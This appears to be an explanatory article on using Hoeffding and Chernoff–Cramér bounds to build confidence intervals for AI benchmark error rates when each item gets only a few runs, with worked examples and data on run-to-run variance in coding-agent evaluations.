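# Hoeffding and Chernoff–Cramér bounds for AI evaluation error rates with few runs per item

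## Error rates, items and repeated runs

AI developers and outside testers usually measure a system by giving it a set of tasks, called a benchmark or evaluation suite, and counting how many it gets wrong. The set might contain 500 software bugs for a coding agent to fix, or several hundred harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse. The share of tasks the system fails is its measured error rate. Developers report this rate when they release a model, and safety teams use it to decide whether a release should go ahead.

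The measured error rate is uncertain because the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed from the results that should contain the true error rate most of the time. Most methods for computing such intervals rely on a large number of observations or on an assumed formula for how difficulty varies from task to task. Hoeffding's bound and the Chernoff–Cramér bound, two classical inequalities of probability theory, require only that each score lies between 0 and 1 and that certain observations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances for another. This makes them attractive when each task gets one, two or three attempts, because so few attempts reveal very little about how noisy any single task is. These assumptions alone do not settle how wide the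 resulting intervals are or which error rate they contain.

### Items, runs and error probabilities

An *item* is one question or task in a suite, and a *run* is one attempt by the system at one item. A run scores 1 if it ends in an error and 0 if it succeeds, so the average score is an error rate. Many benchmarks instead report the success rate, which is one minus the error rate. A suite of m items with k runs on each gives N = mk scores, and X_ij is the score of run j on item i.

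The *item error probability* p_i is the chance that a fresh run on item i ends in an error. The evaluator can't observe p_i, only the *item mean*, which is the average of the k scores on that item. With three runs, the item mean can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An item with p_i = 0.2 passes all three runs with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so three runs without an error are weak evidence that the item never fails.

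An error probability depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, the software around the model, the time limit and the grader, as well as on the model itself. If a second language model does the grading and its verdicts vary, a new run includes a new verdict. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, traces most of the variability in scores to four sources: the wording of the prompt, random sampling of the model's output, disagreement among graders, and the choice of items. An evaluator can average out the effects of the first three by redrawing the prompt, the output and the grade on every run. Repeated runs on the same items do not average out the effect of item choice, because the items are fixed when the suite is assembled.

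### Three different error rates

"The error rate" of a system can mean several things, and their values can differ widely. Suppose a company cares about a large class of coding tasks. Its agent never fails on 80% of them and fails half the time on the other 20%, so the average error probability over the whole class is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A tester draws two tasks and happens to get one of each kind, so the average over the suite is 0.25. The tester plans four runs on each task. If all eight had taken place, the scores, with 1 for a failure, would have been 0, 0, 0, 0 on the first task and 1, 1, 1, 0 on the second, averaging 0.375. But the budget covers only the first run on each task, so the tester sees one success and one failure and reports an error rate of 0.5.

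| Target | What it averages | Value here | What would pin it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population error rate | error probabilities over the whole class of tasks | 0.10 | more items |
| Fixed-list error rate | error probabilities of the items in the suite | 0.25 | more runs on the same items |
| Recorded-grid score | scores in the full table of planned runs | 0.375 | the planned runs not yet made |

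The *fixed-list error rate* is (p_1 + … + p_m)/m, the average over exactly the items in the suite. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, says it is the appropriate quantity when reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed bank of items. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same items, so differences in difficulty between them are not sampling noise. In Ye's extreme example, half the items always succeed and half never do. Every repetition of the test then gives a score of exactly one half, so there is no uncertainty about the fixed-list error rate even though the items differ as much as possible.

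A new set of items from the same source would still give a different figure, which matters to anyone estimating the *population error rate*, the average error probability over the wider set from which the suite came. Stanford AIMS Lab interprets benchmarks this way, treating a 200-item coding suite as a sample from all the coding problems its makers might have used. This interpretation assumes that the items are a random sample from an identifiable population, which is often doubtful. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, built their suite from the hundred most recent public problems on LeetCode, a programming exercise site. They concede that taking every problem from one window of time is not a random draw, and that treating their data as a sample from a wider population is an idealisation. Suites whose makers choose items because they are hard, or because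 they are easy to grade, are even further from a random sample.

The *recorded-grid score* treats a system's outcomes as fixed numbers. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) imagine a plan of 880 coding tasks with five runs each, with the model version, settings and random seeds all specified in advance. Their target is the average over the resulting table of 4,400 outcomes, of which the evaluator sees only some. Chance enters only through the evaluator's random choice of which cells to look at, so the outcomes may depend on one another in any way. The conclusion applies only to the five planned runs of each task, not to the chance of failure on a sixth.

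The right width for an interval depends on whether it describes a model's performance on new problems or only on the problems in the suite. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems under each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. They then computed a *pooled interval*, which treats all of a model's runs as separate observations, as many evaluators would. For the median model, this interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on the 99 problems in the suite.

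### Coverage and honesty

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. A procedure's *coverage* is the probability, over repeated use, that the interval it produces contains the target. What "repeated use" means depends on the target. For the fixed-list error rate, it means fresh runs on the same items. For the population error rate, it means fresh runs on fresh items. For the recorded-grid score, it means a fresh random selection of cells from the same table of outcomes. The same formula can have 99% coverage under one of these readings and 70% under another.

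An interval is *honest* if its coverage is at least the stated level in every case its assumptions allow, at the actual sample size. Cheng and colleagues use the word in this sense, requiring their guarantee to hold for every possible table of outcomes. Many familiar 95% intervals have coverage that only approaches 95% as the number of observations grows. One example is the textbook normal interval, q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N), where q is the observed error rate and N is the number of observations. Suppose the system errs on 1% of runs and the evaluator makes 100 independent runs. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, no error turns up. Then q = 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true value. Its coverage in this case therefore cannot exceed about 63%. Low error rates like this are common in safety testing.

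The interval from 0 to 1 is always honest, because it contains every possible error rate, but it is uninformative, so width also matters. For a symmetric interval, width can be stated as the *half-width*, the distance from the estimate to either end. An evaluator who observes an error rate of 5% and wants to show that the true rate is below 10% needs a half-width under 5 percentage points.

### Why identical runs differ

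If runs on the same item always agreed, one run per item would give the fixed-list error rate exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest direct test of whether they do. It evaluates agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used suite of 500 real software issues from GitHub, in which automated unit tests decide whether an agent has resolved the issue. Evaluators usually run an agent once per task on such suites and report the share of tasks it solved.

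Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its commands. One was their own minimal nano-agent and the other was the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They tested each pairing at the recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token (a word or a piece of one). At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the output is the same every time. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations on the full suite ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task).

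The table gives the average success rate over the ten sweeps of the suite, in percent, with the standard deviation between sweeps.

| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
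| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten sweeps ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. An evaluator who ran the suite once could have reported any figure within that gap. The range of ten draws from a normal distribution is typically about three standard deviations, so standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points would produce gaps of about this size.

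Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was larger than at the suggested temperature in four of the six pairings and smaller in none. It exceeded 1.5 points in three of the six. The change also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym. Someone who sets the temperature to 0 to get a steadier score may therefore measure the error rate of a noticeably worse system.

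This happens because computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests a server is handling in the same batch. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits is enough to swap their ranking. Bjarnason and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues, and by Horace He with Thinking Machines Lab, for the effects of rounding, hardware and batch size.

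Once a token is swapped, the model bases everything it writes afterwards on the changed text. On one Django issue, two temperature-0 runs of Qwen3-32B on nano-agent produced identical text for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right spot and solved the task. For DeepSWE-preview on the same scaffold, temperature 0 moved the median point of first divergence from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a long task.

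Other causes lie outside the model. Tools respond at different speeds, and a slow response can make a run fail by exceeding its time limit. Zhou and colleagues found that 7.3% of their runs ended in a time-limit verdict, and note that such verdicts can differ between two submissions of identical code. The companies that host models can also change them without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the agent versions and model names but could not control the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model. Such a change halfway through an evaluation would affect many runs at once, so those runs would no longer be independent.

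Bjarnason and colleagues report the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts and the share that it solves on all five. The difference between them is the share of tasks with mixed outcomes. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, the two shares were 52.9% and 15.5%, so about 37% of tasks were mixed. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0.2, they were 76.2% and 49.1%, so about 27% were mixed. On the shorter LeetCode problems of Zhou and colleagues, at temperature 0.3, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems, so about 20% were mixed. Run-to-run noise is therefore not minimal for agents that work through dozens of steps, even though their final score is a plain pass or fail. Stanford AIMS Lab remarks that this noise is usually minimal for items with right-or-wrong scores because most models answer them deterministically,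 which may well hold for multiple-choice questions.

From the measured standard deviations Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many sweeps an evaluator needs to detect a real difference between two agents. If the true success rates differ by Δ and the standard deviation between sweeps is σ, each agent needs about

n ≥ 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ / Δ)²

sweeps. Here z_α/2 and z_β are cut-off points of the normal distribution. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, that is, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement requires 9 sweeps per agent and a 1-point improvement 36. At the smallest observed σ, 0.7 points, the 1-point improvement takes 8 sweeps, and at the largest, 1.8 points, it takes 51. A 10-point improvement shows up in a single sweep. Many published gains are of 2 or 3 points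 and rest on one sweep per system, so some of them may be no more than a lucky draw.

The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed across sweeps. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a test of normality, though with ten sweeps each the test could detect only gross departures. A standard deviation estimated from ten sweeps can easily be off by a quarter, and the required number of sweeps grows with its square, so an estimate of 36 sweeps might really be 25 or 55. All the sweeps used the same 500 tasks, so the analysis applies only to those tasks and not to other software issues. The evidence also covers only three open-weight models on a single kind of task. The strongest models of late 2026 may vary less on this suite, since an agent that solves nearly every task has little room to vary, but their scores could still vary widely on suites they find hard.

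### How many runs evaluators make

Few evaluators make close to 36 runs per item. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka collect some typical cases from research on coding agents. In a 2026 study of agent software, Fan and colleagues ran each setting once per task. HarnessTax, a comparison of seven models in three agent programs, averaged three attempts on samples of 30 tasks. The guidance for MLE-bench, a suite of 75 data-science competitions, recommends at least three runs because agents vary so much.

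The large developers do somewhat better on their headline results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) averages over five runs per item unless it states otherwise, with exceptions both above and below five.

| Suite | Items | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (long engineering tasks) | 34 | 5 |
| ArXivMath, June 2026 (research mathematics) | 49 | 4 |
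| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 10 or 15; public leaderboard 5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific workflows) | 70 | 10 or 12; public leaderboard 3 |
| CritPT-Corrected (theoretical physics) | 71 | 16 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 113 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software engineering) | 300 | 5 |

Safety tests can use fewer runs per item. In the company's automated behavioural audit, in which one AI system probes another for bad conduct, two different investigator models each investigate every starting scenario once. The two runs are not exact repeats, because the investigator changes. The audit emphasises breadth over repetition, with more than 4,100 investigations per model tested.

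Evaluators run each item only a few times mainly because runs take so much time and money. According to Anthropic, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single FrontierSWE task. At that pace, five runs on each of 34 tasks would take about 3,400 hours of agent time for one model. Shorter tasks are cheaper but can still cost several dollars each. On CursorBench, a suite of everyday coding work, Fable 5.1 at medium effort cost $3.53 per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort cost $5.69. At the latter price, three runs on each of 100 items cost about $1,700, and thirty runs cost about $17,000. Developers pay this again for every model they test, and often for several effort levels of the same model. Prices also depend heavily on the software around the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate at list prices that the same job cost $0.08 per run through one agent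 program and $1.86 through another, mainly because the host could reuse different amounts of text from its cache. Bjarnason and colleagues used more than 25 billion tokens in their experiment, and the two models they hosted themselves took about 3,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips.

There is also a statistical reason to limit repeats. When the target is the population error rate, money spent repeating an old item would often be better spent on a new one. On the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. Anthropic similarly reports that a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. Repeats still matter when the target is the error rate on the fixed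 list, because variation between runs is then the only source of uncertainty.

Research on how often a model solves a problem at least once in many tries does use hundreds of runs, and Ye cites work with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Those samples are mostly short answers that a program can check, rather than days of agent work.

### An example with three runs per item

A single invented data set will serve to compare the different intervals. A suite has 100 items, and the evaluator makes three runs on each, 300 in all. The runs produce 15 errors, with this distribution over items:

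| Errors in three runs | Number of items | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 93 | 0 |

The observed error rate is 15/300, or 5%. A single sweep of the suite would have given a rate between 3% and 7%, because three items always failed and four others sometimes did.

The errors cluster on a few items, as they do in practice. A standard measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between items rather than between runs of the same item. It is 0 if all items have the same error probability and 1 if runs on an item always agree. With the estimator that Zhou and colleagues use, the example has an intraclass correlation of about 0.72, and their median over models was 0.744. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for agents, reports 0.655 from five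 extra runs of one configuration on each of 29 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% interval was wide, from 0.389 to 0.846.

The same 15 errors support different conclusions about the three targets. If the plan was for exactly three runs per item, the recorded-grid score is 5%, with no uncertainty. If the plan was for five, 200 cells are still unseen, and without further assumptions the score could be anywhere from 15/500 to 215/500, or 3% to 43%. The fixed-list error rate depends on 100 unknown probabilities, most of them for items that have never failed. Those 93 items might have no chance of failing, or each might fail on average once in a hundred runs, in which case the chance of 279 clean runs would still be about 6%. For the population error rate, the evaluator must also allow for chance in which items were sampled, since this suite includes three hopeless items but another hundred items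 might have included one or six.

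## Hoeffding's bound and the interval it gives

Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that the average of several independent scores lands far from its expected value. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published it in 1963. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, with observed average q and expected average μ,

P(q − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

for every ε > 0. The same limit applies to the chance that q falls short of μ by ε or more.

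In an evaluation, q is the observed error rate. If the items are fixed, each item gets the same number of runs, and all runs are independent, μ is the fixed-list error rate. In the example of 100 items with three runs each, n is 300, so the chance that the observed rate exceeds the fixed-list rate by 5 percentage points or more is at most exp(−1.5), or about 22%.

The formula doesn't include the variance or describe how difficulty varies from item to item, because the proof uses the limits on the scores instead.

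### From Markov's inequality to an exponential bound

Sutherland (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities*, a set of university lecture notes, starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity Y is never negative, then for any t > 0

P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y]/t,

where E[Y] is the expected value of Y. The reason is that Y is at least t whenever the event happens and at least 0 otherwise, so its average is at least t times the probability of the event. The same arithmetic applies to any list of numbers. The example suite has 0.15 errors per item on average, so at most 0.15/3 = 5% of its items can have three errors. In fact 3% do.

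Markov's inequality alone gives weak bounds, but Y can be any non-negative function of the scores, and some functions give much tighter bounds than others. Using the squared distance between the average and its expected value gives Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance but becomes very loose when the evaluator wants high confidence. Sutherland illustrates this with the average of n normally distributed observations. The average has standard deviation σ/√n, and the table gives the distance from the true mean, in multiples of σ/√n, that each method needs for a given chance of a miss.

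| Chance of a miss | Exact normal value | Exponential bound | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 4.5 | 100.0 |

The exponential bound comes from a different choice of Y. Let S be the sum of the scores, and let u be any positive number. The event that S exceeds its expected value by t or more is the same as the event that exp(u(S − E[S])) is at least exp(ut). Markov's inequality then gives

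P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−ut) × E[exp(u(S − E[S]))].

The last factor, as a function of u, is the moment generating function of S − E[S]. Its derivatives at u = 0 are the mean, variance and higher moments of the deviation, so it contains much more information than the variance alone.

Independence makes this factor manageable. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. The moment generating function of the sum therefore splits into one factor for each run:

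E[exp(u(S − E[S]))] = E[exp(u(X₁ − E[X₁]))] × … × E[exp(u(X_n − E[X_n]))].

This is the only step that uses independence. If the three runs on each item always agreed, the 300 scores would amount to 100 independent ones, and the correct exponent would be a third as large.

### Hoeffding's lemma and the choice of u

Each factor still depends on an unknown error probability. Hoeffding's lemma removes it by putting the same ceiling on every factor. If X always lies between a and b, then

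E[exp(u(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(u²(b − a)²/8).

For a run scored 0 or 1 with error probability p, Sutherland proves this by looking at the logarithm of the moment generating function before centring, ψ(u) = ln(1 − p + p eᵘ). At u = 0 its value is 0 and its slope is p. Its second derivative is r(1 − r), where r = p eᵘ/(1 − p + p eᵘ) is a number between 0 and 1. A product of this form is never more than 1/4, which it reaches at r = 1/2. Taylor's theorem then gives

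ψ(u) ≤ pu + u²/8.

Subtracting pu, which accounts for the mean, leaves u²/8, as the lemma requires for a range of length 1.

The proof needs one more step for scores with partial credit. The curve exp(ux) bends upwards, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies on or below the line joining its endpoints, which gives exp(ux) ≤ 1 − x + x eᵘ. Taking expected values on both sides shows that a partial-credit score has a moment generating function no larger than that of a 0/1 score with the same mean, so pass-or-fail scoring is the worst case for this proof.

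With n scores between 0 and 1, multiplying the ceilings gives exp(nu²/8). Writing t = nε, the chance that the average is too high by ε or more is at most

exp(−nuε + nu²/8).

This holds for every positive u, so we choose the u that minimizes the right-hand side. With 300 runs and ε = 0.05, u = 0.1 gives a limit of 32%, u = 0.2 gives 22%, and u = 0.4 gives a trivial 100%. The exponent is a quadratic in u with its minimum at u = 4ε, which gives Hoeffding's bound, exp(−2nε²).

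### Scores with different means and ranges

The derivation does not require the scores to have the same distribution. Each score contributes its own factor, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds that factor whatever the error probability is. An item that fails 1% of the time can therefore be combined with one that fails 90% of the time, and the bound applies to the average of their error probabilities.

The ranges can differ too. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the form for independent variables X_i that lie between a_i and b_i:

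P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²).

This form is useful when some items count for more than others. Suppose an evaluator gives ten critical items half of the total weight in the example suite, and the other 90 items share the rest. Each run then has a weight of 1/60 on a critical item and 1/540 on any other item. A run can change the weighted error rate by at most its weight, so its weight is its range. The squares of the weights add up to 0.0093, compared with 1/300 = 0.0033 for equal weights. Hoeffding's interval is therefore as wide as it would be with about 108 equally weighted runs, although the suite has 300 runs.

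Some newer intervals for bounded scores place stricter conditions on the means than Hoeffding's bound, which restricts only their average. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, study one that was shorter in simulation than every other interval they tried. It inverts a test, and the theorem that proves the test valid requires every observation's expected value to be no higher than the value being tested. The theorem therefore covers observations with a common mean, even if their distributions differ in other ways. An evaluation suite with easy and hard items doesn't meet this condition, because some items have error probabilities above the average.

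### Turning the bound into an interval

To get a confidence interval, the evaluator chooses α, the chance of a miss that is acceptable, and solves for ε. A two-sided interval can miss in two ways, so each direction gets α/2. Setting exp(−2nε²) = α/2 gives the half-width

ε = √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

The interval is q ± ε. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, point out that it can extend below 0 or above 1. Cutting off the excess does not reduce its coverage, they note, because the true value is never in the part removed.

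| Observations | Half-width at 95% | Half-width at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.163 |
| 300 | 0.078 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.051 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence widens the interval by only about 20%, because its width depends on α through a logarithm, but halving the width takes four times as many runs.

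For the example suite, with 15 errors in 300 runs, the 95% interval is 5% ± 7.8 points, or 0% to 12.8% after cutting off the negative part. This treats the 300 runs as independent observations of a fixed list, which is valid only under conditions that need separate attention. An evaluator who only wants an upper limit can put all of α on one side, which replaces ln(2/α) with ln(1/α) and lowers the limit to 12.1%. With either version, the evaluator cannot conclude that the error rate is below 10%.

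Solving the same formula for n gives the number of runs needed for a half-width of ε:

n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2ε²).

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends this rule for planning tests of claims about how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Each test changes something inside the model and scores the result between 0 and 1. Separating an observed 5% from 10% needs a half-width of 5 points, which takes 738 runs, or 600 with a one-sided limit. On the 100-item suite, 600 runs would mean six per item.

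The evaluator has to fix n before seeing the results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* warns that the formula does not justify checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks favourable. Each check adds another chance that a lucky sequence of successes will produce an interval that misses the true rate, and the 5% error probability applies to only one check.

### What two or three runs reveal about one item

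An evaluator may also want to know which items the system can be trusted with. The same formula applies to a single item, with n equal to the number of runs on it, but with only a few runs the interval covers most of the range from 0 to 1.

| Result on one item | 95% interval for its error probability |
|---|---|
| 0 errors in 2 runs | 0 to 0.96 |
| 1 error in 2 runs | 0 to 1 |
| 2 errors in 2 runs | 0.04 to 1 |
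| 0 errors in 3 runs | 0 to 0.78 |
| 1 or 2 errors in 3 runs | 0 to 1 |
| 3 errors in 3 runs | 0.22 to 1 |

In the example suite, each of the 93 items without an error could have an error probability as high as 78%. For the four items with mixed results, the bound doesn't rule out any error probability.

Most of this width comes from having so few runs. An item with an error probability of 0.7 passes three runs in a row 2.7% of the time, so a two-sided 95% interval that allows 2.5% in each tail cannot exclude 0.7 after three passes. For an item with no errors in three runs, an exact binomial calculation lowers the upper limit only from 0.78 to 0.71.

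Statements about all 100 items at once are harder still. Suppose every item has an error probability just above 0.784, the upper limit for a clean item. Each item then has about a 1% chance of passing all three runs and getting an interval that misses. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 100 items is about 64%. To keep the total chance of any miss below 5%, the evaluator can divide α by the number of items, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. The half-width for each item becomes

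√(ln(2 × 100/0.05)/(2 × 3)) = 1.18.

This half-width is larger than the whole range of possible error rates, so every interval runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the results. Four runs per item would give the same intervals. With five runs, an item with no errors would get an interval from 0 to 0.91. A half-width of 10 percentage points for every item would take 415 runs per item, or 41,500 in all.

Averaging over the suite gives a much narrower interval because the deviations on different items partly cancel. Pooling 300 runs instead of using one item's three reduces the half-width from 0.78 to 0.078, because the half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The bound is therefore informative about the suite's average error rate but not very informative about any single item's.

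Adding more items does not narrow the intervals for individual items. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) considers observations that fall at random into K groups, with a separate Hoeffding interval for each group. The interval must be right with probability 1 − α for a randomly chosen group, which is easier than being right for all groups at once. The limit on the average width is 2√ln(2/α) × √(K/n). If the groups are items, K/n is one divided by the average number of runs per item. With three runs per item and α = 0.05, the limit is about 2.2, however large the suite is.

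They also prove that no other method can fully avoid the problem when every item is new and appears only once. Suppose the variance of run outcomes is at least v on every item. Then any interval for a new item's error probability that is valid without further assumptions has an average width of at least 2(1 − α)v. If all error probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, v is 0.09, and a 95% interval is at least 0.17 wide on average, even after a million items. With one run per item, a set of items that each fail half the time gives the same pattern of results as a set in which half the items always fail and the rest never do.

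The evaluator can also estimate how many items are unreliable without drawing a separate conclusion about each one. For each item, the evaluator records whether it reached a given number of successes and treats these yes-or-no results as the scores. Ye includes Hoeffding intervals of this kind among the methods that remain valid for a fixed list of items with unequal success probabilities. The same approach works for errors. In the example, 7% of items had at least one error in three runs, 5% had at least two and 3% had three. Dividing α equally among these three shares gives each a half-width of √(ln(6/0.05)/(2 × 100)), or 15.5 points. In a fresh set of three runs, the expected share of items that fail every time is therefore at most 18.5%, which is an imprecise but still informative bound.

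### Why the scores need a known range

A parametric noise model would make the intervals narrower by assuming more. An evaluator might assume that the items' error probabilities follow a two-parameter curve and estimate both parameters from the whole suite. With two or three runs per item, there is little data to check that curve. The limits on the scores need no such check because the scoring rule sets them; a pass/fail grader, for example, can return only two scores. The scoring rule does not guarantee that the runs are independent, which depends on how the evaluator makes them.

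Jain and colleagues also assume known bounds on the values in a numerical integration problem, where they estimate an average from a limited number of random replicates. Other assumptions can also give intervals that are valid at finite sample sizes, such as a known limit on kurtosis, a measure of how prone a distribution is to extreme values. Jain and colleagues prefer known bounds because one can be certain of them in more situations.

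Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for a mean exists if the only assumption is that the mean is finite. An interval that is valid for every such distribution must contain every number with probability at least 1 − α, so its expected length is infinite.

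An example illustrates the short proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent that trades shares and wants an interval for its average profit per run. The agent makes a few dollars in each of 300 runs. A second agent behaves identically except that, once in a million runs, it loses a billion dollars, which lowers its average by about $1,000 per run. Yet 300 runs of the second agent will look exactly like runs of the first with probability 99.97%. A valid 95% interval must contain the second agent's average at least 95% of the time when that agent is tested. Because the data are nearly always the same, the interval must also contain that average almost 95% of the time when the first agent is tested.

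We can make the imagined disaster rarer and larger without changing the average. A loss of a trillion dollars once in a billion runs also costs $1,000 per run on average, and 300 runs are even less likely to include it. Making the disaster ever rarer raises the required probability to the full 95%. The same argument works for any other average, including a large profit.

This construction fails when error scores lie between 0 and 1, because an event that happens once in a million runs can then change the average error rate by at most one in a million. To move the average by 5 percentage points, an event must happen in at least 5% of runs, and 300 independent runs will almost certainly include some.

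Hoeffding's bound requires a range known before the test, because the largest value in the data may not be the largest possible. If every run has a limit of 20 hours, the running time lies between 0 and 20, and the half-width for its average over 300 runs is 20 × 0.078, or about 1.6 hours. Without a time limit, the longest run so far can't serve as the upper limit, since a later run might take a month. Similarly, the bound works for a harm score from 0 to 10, but not for an estimate of damage in dollars unless the evaluator caps it.

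### The cost of allowing for the largest variance

Hoeffding's half-width depends only on n and α. With 300 runs and α = 0.05, it is 7.8 points whether the system makes 15 errors or 150. The evaluator can therefore calculate the width before any runs, but the interval doesn't get narrower when the error rate is low.

The loss comes from the step in Hoeffding's lemma that replaces r(1 − r) with 1/4. The variance of a 0/1 score with error probability p is p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only at p = 1/2. At p = 0.05 it is 0.0475, less than a fifth of that. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, describe Hoeffding's interval as assuming the worst-case variance of 1/4. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the best possible rate, but the constant factor is too large when the scores vary little.

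For the example suite, Hoeffding's 95% interval is about 3.2 times as wide as the normal approximation's, for two reasons. First, Hoeffding's half-width equals 2.72 standard deviations of the average when the variance is 1/4, compared with 1.96 for the normal approximation, a factor of 1.39. Second, the bound allows for a standard deviation of 0.5 per score, while the standard deviation at an error rate of 5% is only 0.22, which adds a factor of 2.29. Part of the extra width is needed to guarantee coverage at every sample size, which the normal interval does not do.

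Shekhar and Ramdas compare several guaranteed intervals on simulated 0/1 data with means of 0.5 and 0.95. A mean of 0.95 gives the same variance as an error rate of 5%. At that mean, the intervals that adapt to the variance become clearly narrower than Hoeffding's as n grows. An interval based on the true variance would eventually be about 44% as wide as Hoeffding's.

Hoeffding's interval has the most excess width when the system makes no errors. After 300 clean runs, the 95% interval still extends up to 7.8%. If the average error probability were 7.8%, the chance of 300 independent runs without an error would be at most about 1 in 40 billion. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper bound, which avoids much of this excess width by depending on p instead of using the worst case over all p.

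## The Chernoff–Cramér bound and how sharp it is

Hoeffding's interval is too wide at low error rates because it allows for the largest possible variance. The Chernoff–Cramér bound uses the same exponential argument but keeps the error probability in the formula. Take n independent scores between 0 and 1 whose expected values average p. For any level a above p, the observed rate q satisfies

P(q ≥ a) ≤ exp(−n KL(a‖p)),

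where

KL(a‖p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

The relative entropy KL(a‖p), also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when a equals p and grows as a moves away from p. Counting successes instead of errors gives the same bound on the chance that q is at most a, for a below p.

Harald Cramér published a theorem in 1938 about how quickly such probabilities shrink. Herman Chernoff described the bound in 1952 and later credited the idea to Herman Rubin. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the bound holds for all independent random variables between 0 and 1.

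### Keeping the full moment generating function

Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2015), in *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method*, set out Hoeffding's derivation in a few lines. It starts, as before, from Markov's inequality and independence. For any u > 0,

P(q ≥ a) ≤ exp(−nua) × E[exp(uX₁)] × … × E[exp(uX_n)].

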